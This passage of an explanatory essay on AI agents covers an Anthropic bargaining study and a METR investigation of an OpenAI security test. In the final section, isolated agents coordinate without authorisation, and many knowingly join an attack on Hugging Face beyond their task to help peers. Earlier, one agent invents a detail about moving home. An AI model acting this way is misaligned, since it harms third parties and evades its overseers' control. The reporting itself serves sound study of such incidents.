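The instructions employees gave their agents did little to improve prices. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less, and they did not sell for significantly more once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices. If this holds elsewhere, someone with a weak agent can't compensate by telling it to bargain harder.

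Anthropic reports that people did not notice when they had the weaker model, Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But an average near 4 doesn't show that each deal was fair, because ratings of deals that were unfair to the buyer can cancel out ratings of deals that were unfair to the seller.

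The employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This group is too small to show that people are indifferent, so the study leaves open how many would notice a weak agent. For the difference to be statistically significant, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's result. If two-thirds of all such people preferred the Opus result, a sample of this size would show a significant difference only about 38% of the time.

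Another limit is that nobody exchanged any goods in the unequal markets. The employees were judging hypothetical results, such as a bicycle selling for $38 when a colleague's agent could have sold it for $65. They were also colleagues who had volunteered and were using their employer's money, and some told their agents to be nice. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder and examine the results more closely.

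The market worked partly because Anthropic supplied the norms. It promised that participants could carry out the deals their agents made, and it paid the balances. Without such an organiser, it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad purchase. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, invented a detail about moving into a new home. In Singh's terms, an agent can create a commitment for its principal without the principal ever seeing it. Requiring approval for each deal would prevent this but would be less convenient. Anthropic acknowledges that legal rules for such transactions don't yet exist.

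Anthropic published the data behind its statistics, but an ordinary customer wouldn't have comparable data. A seller who gets $38 for a bicycle can't observe the market in which a better agent got $65. A regulator looking for this kind of inequality would need to know which model represented each party, what it was told to do and the lowest or highest price its principal would accept. In a commercial market, the platform might be the only one with all this information.

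### Coordination that nobody authorised

During a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had developed conventions for claiming shared work, vetoing a step and calling a halt, though these sometimes broke down. The agents expected certain conduct of one another, but no principal had authorised the arrangement and the company they attacked had no say in it, so the norms had no legitimacy however well they worked. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help their peers. OpenAI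 had to answer for the incident. It published its own report and let the investigators work on its premises for six days. It also set the dates and questions in scope and could redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour, and its data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about why they were disposed to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to check whether particular training runs reinforced such conduct, which independent researchers could do only with deep access to the developer's records.
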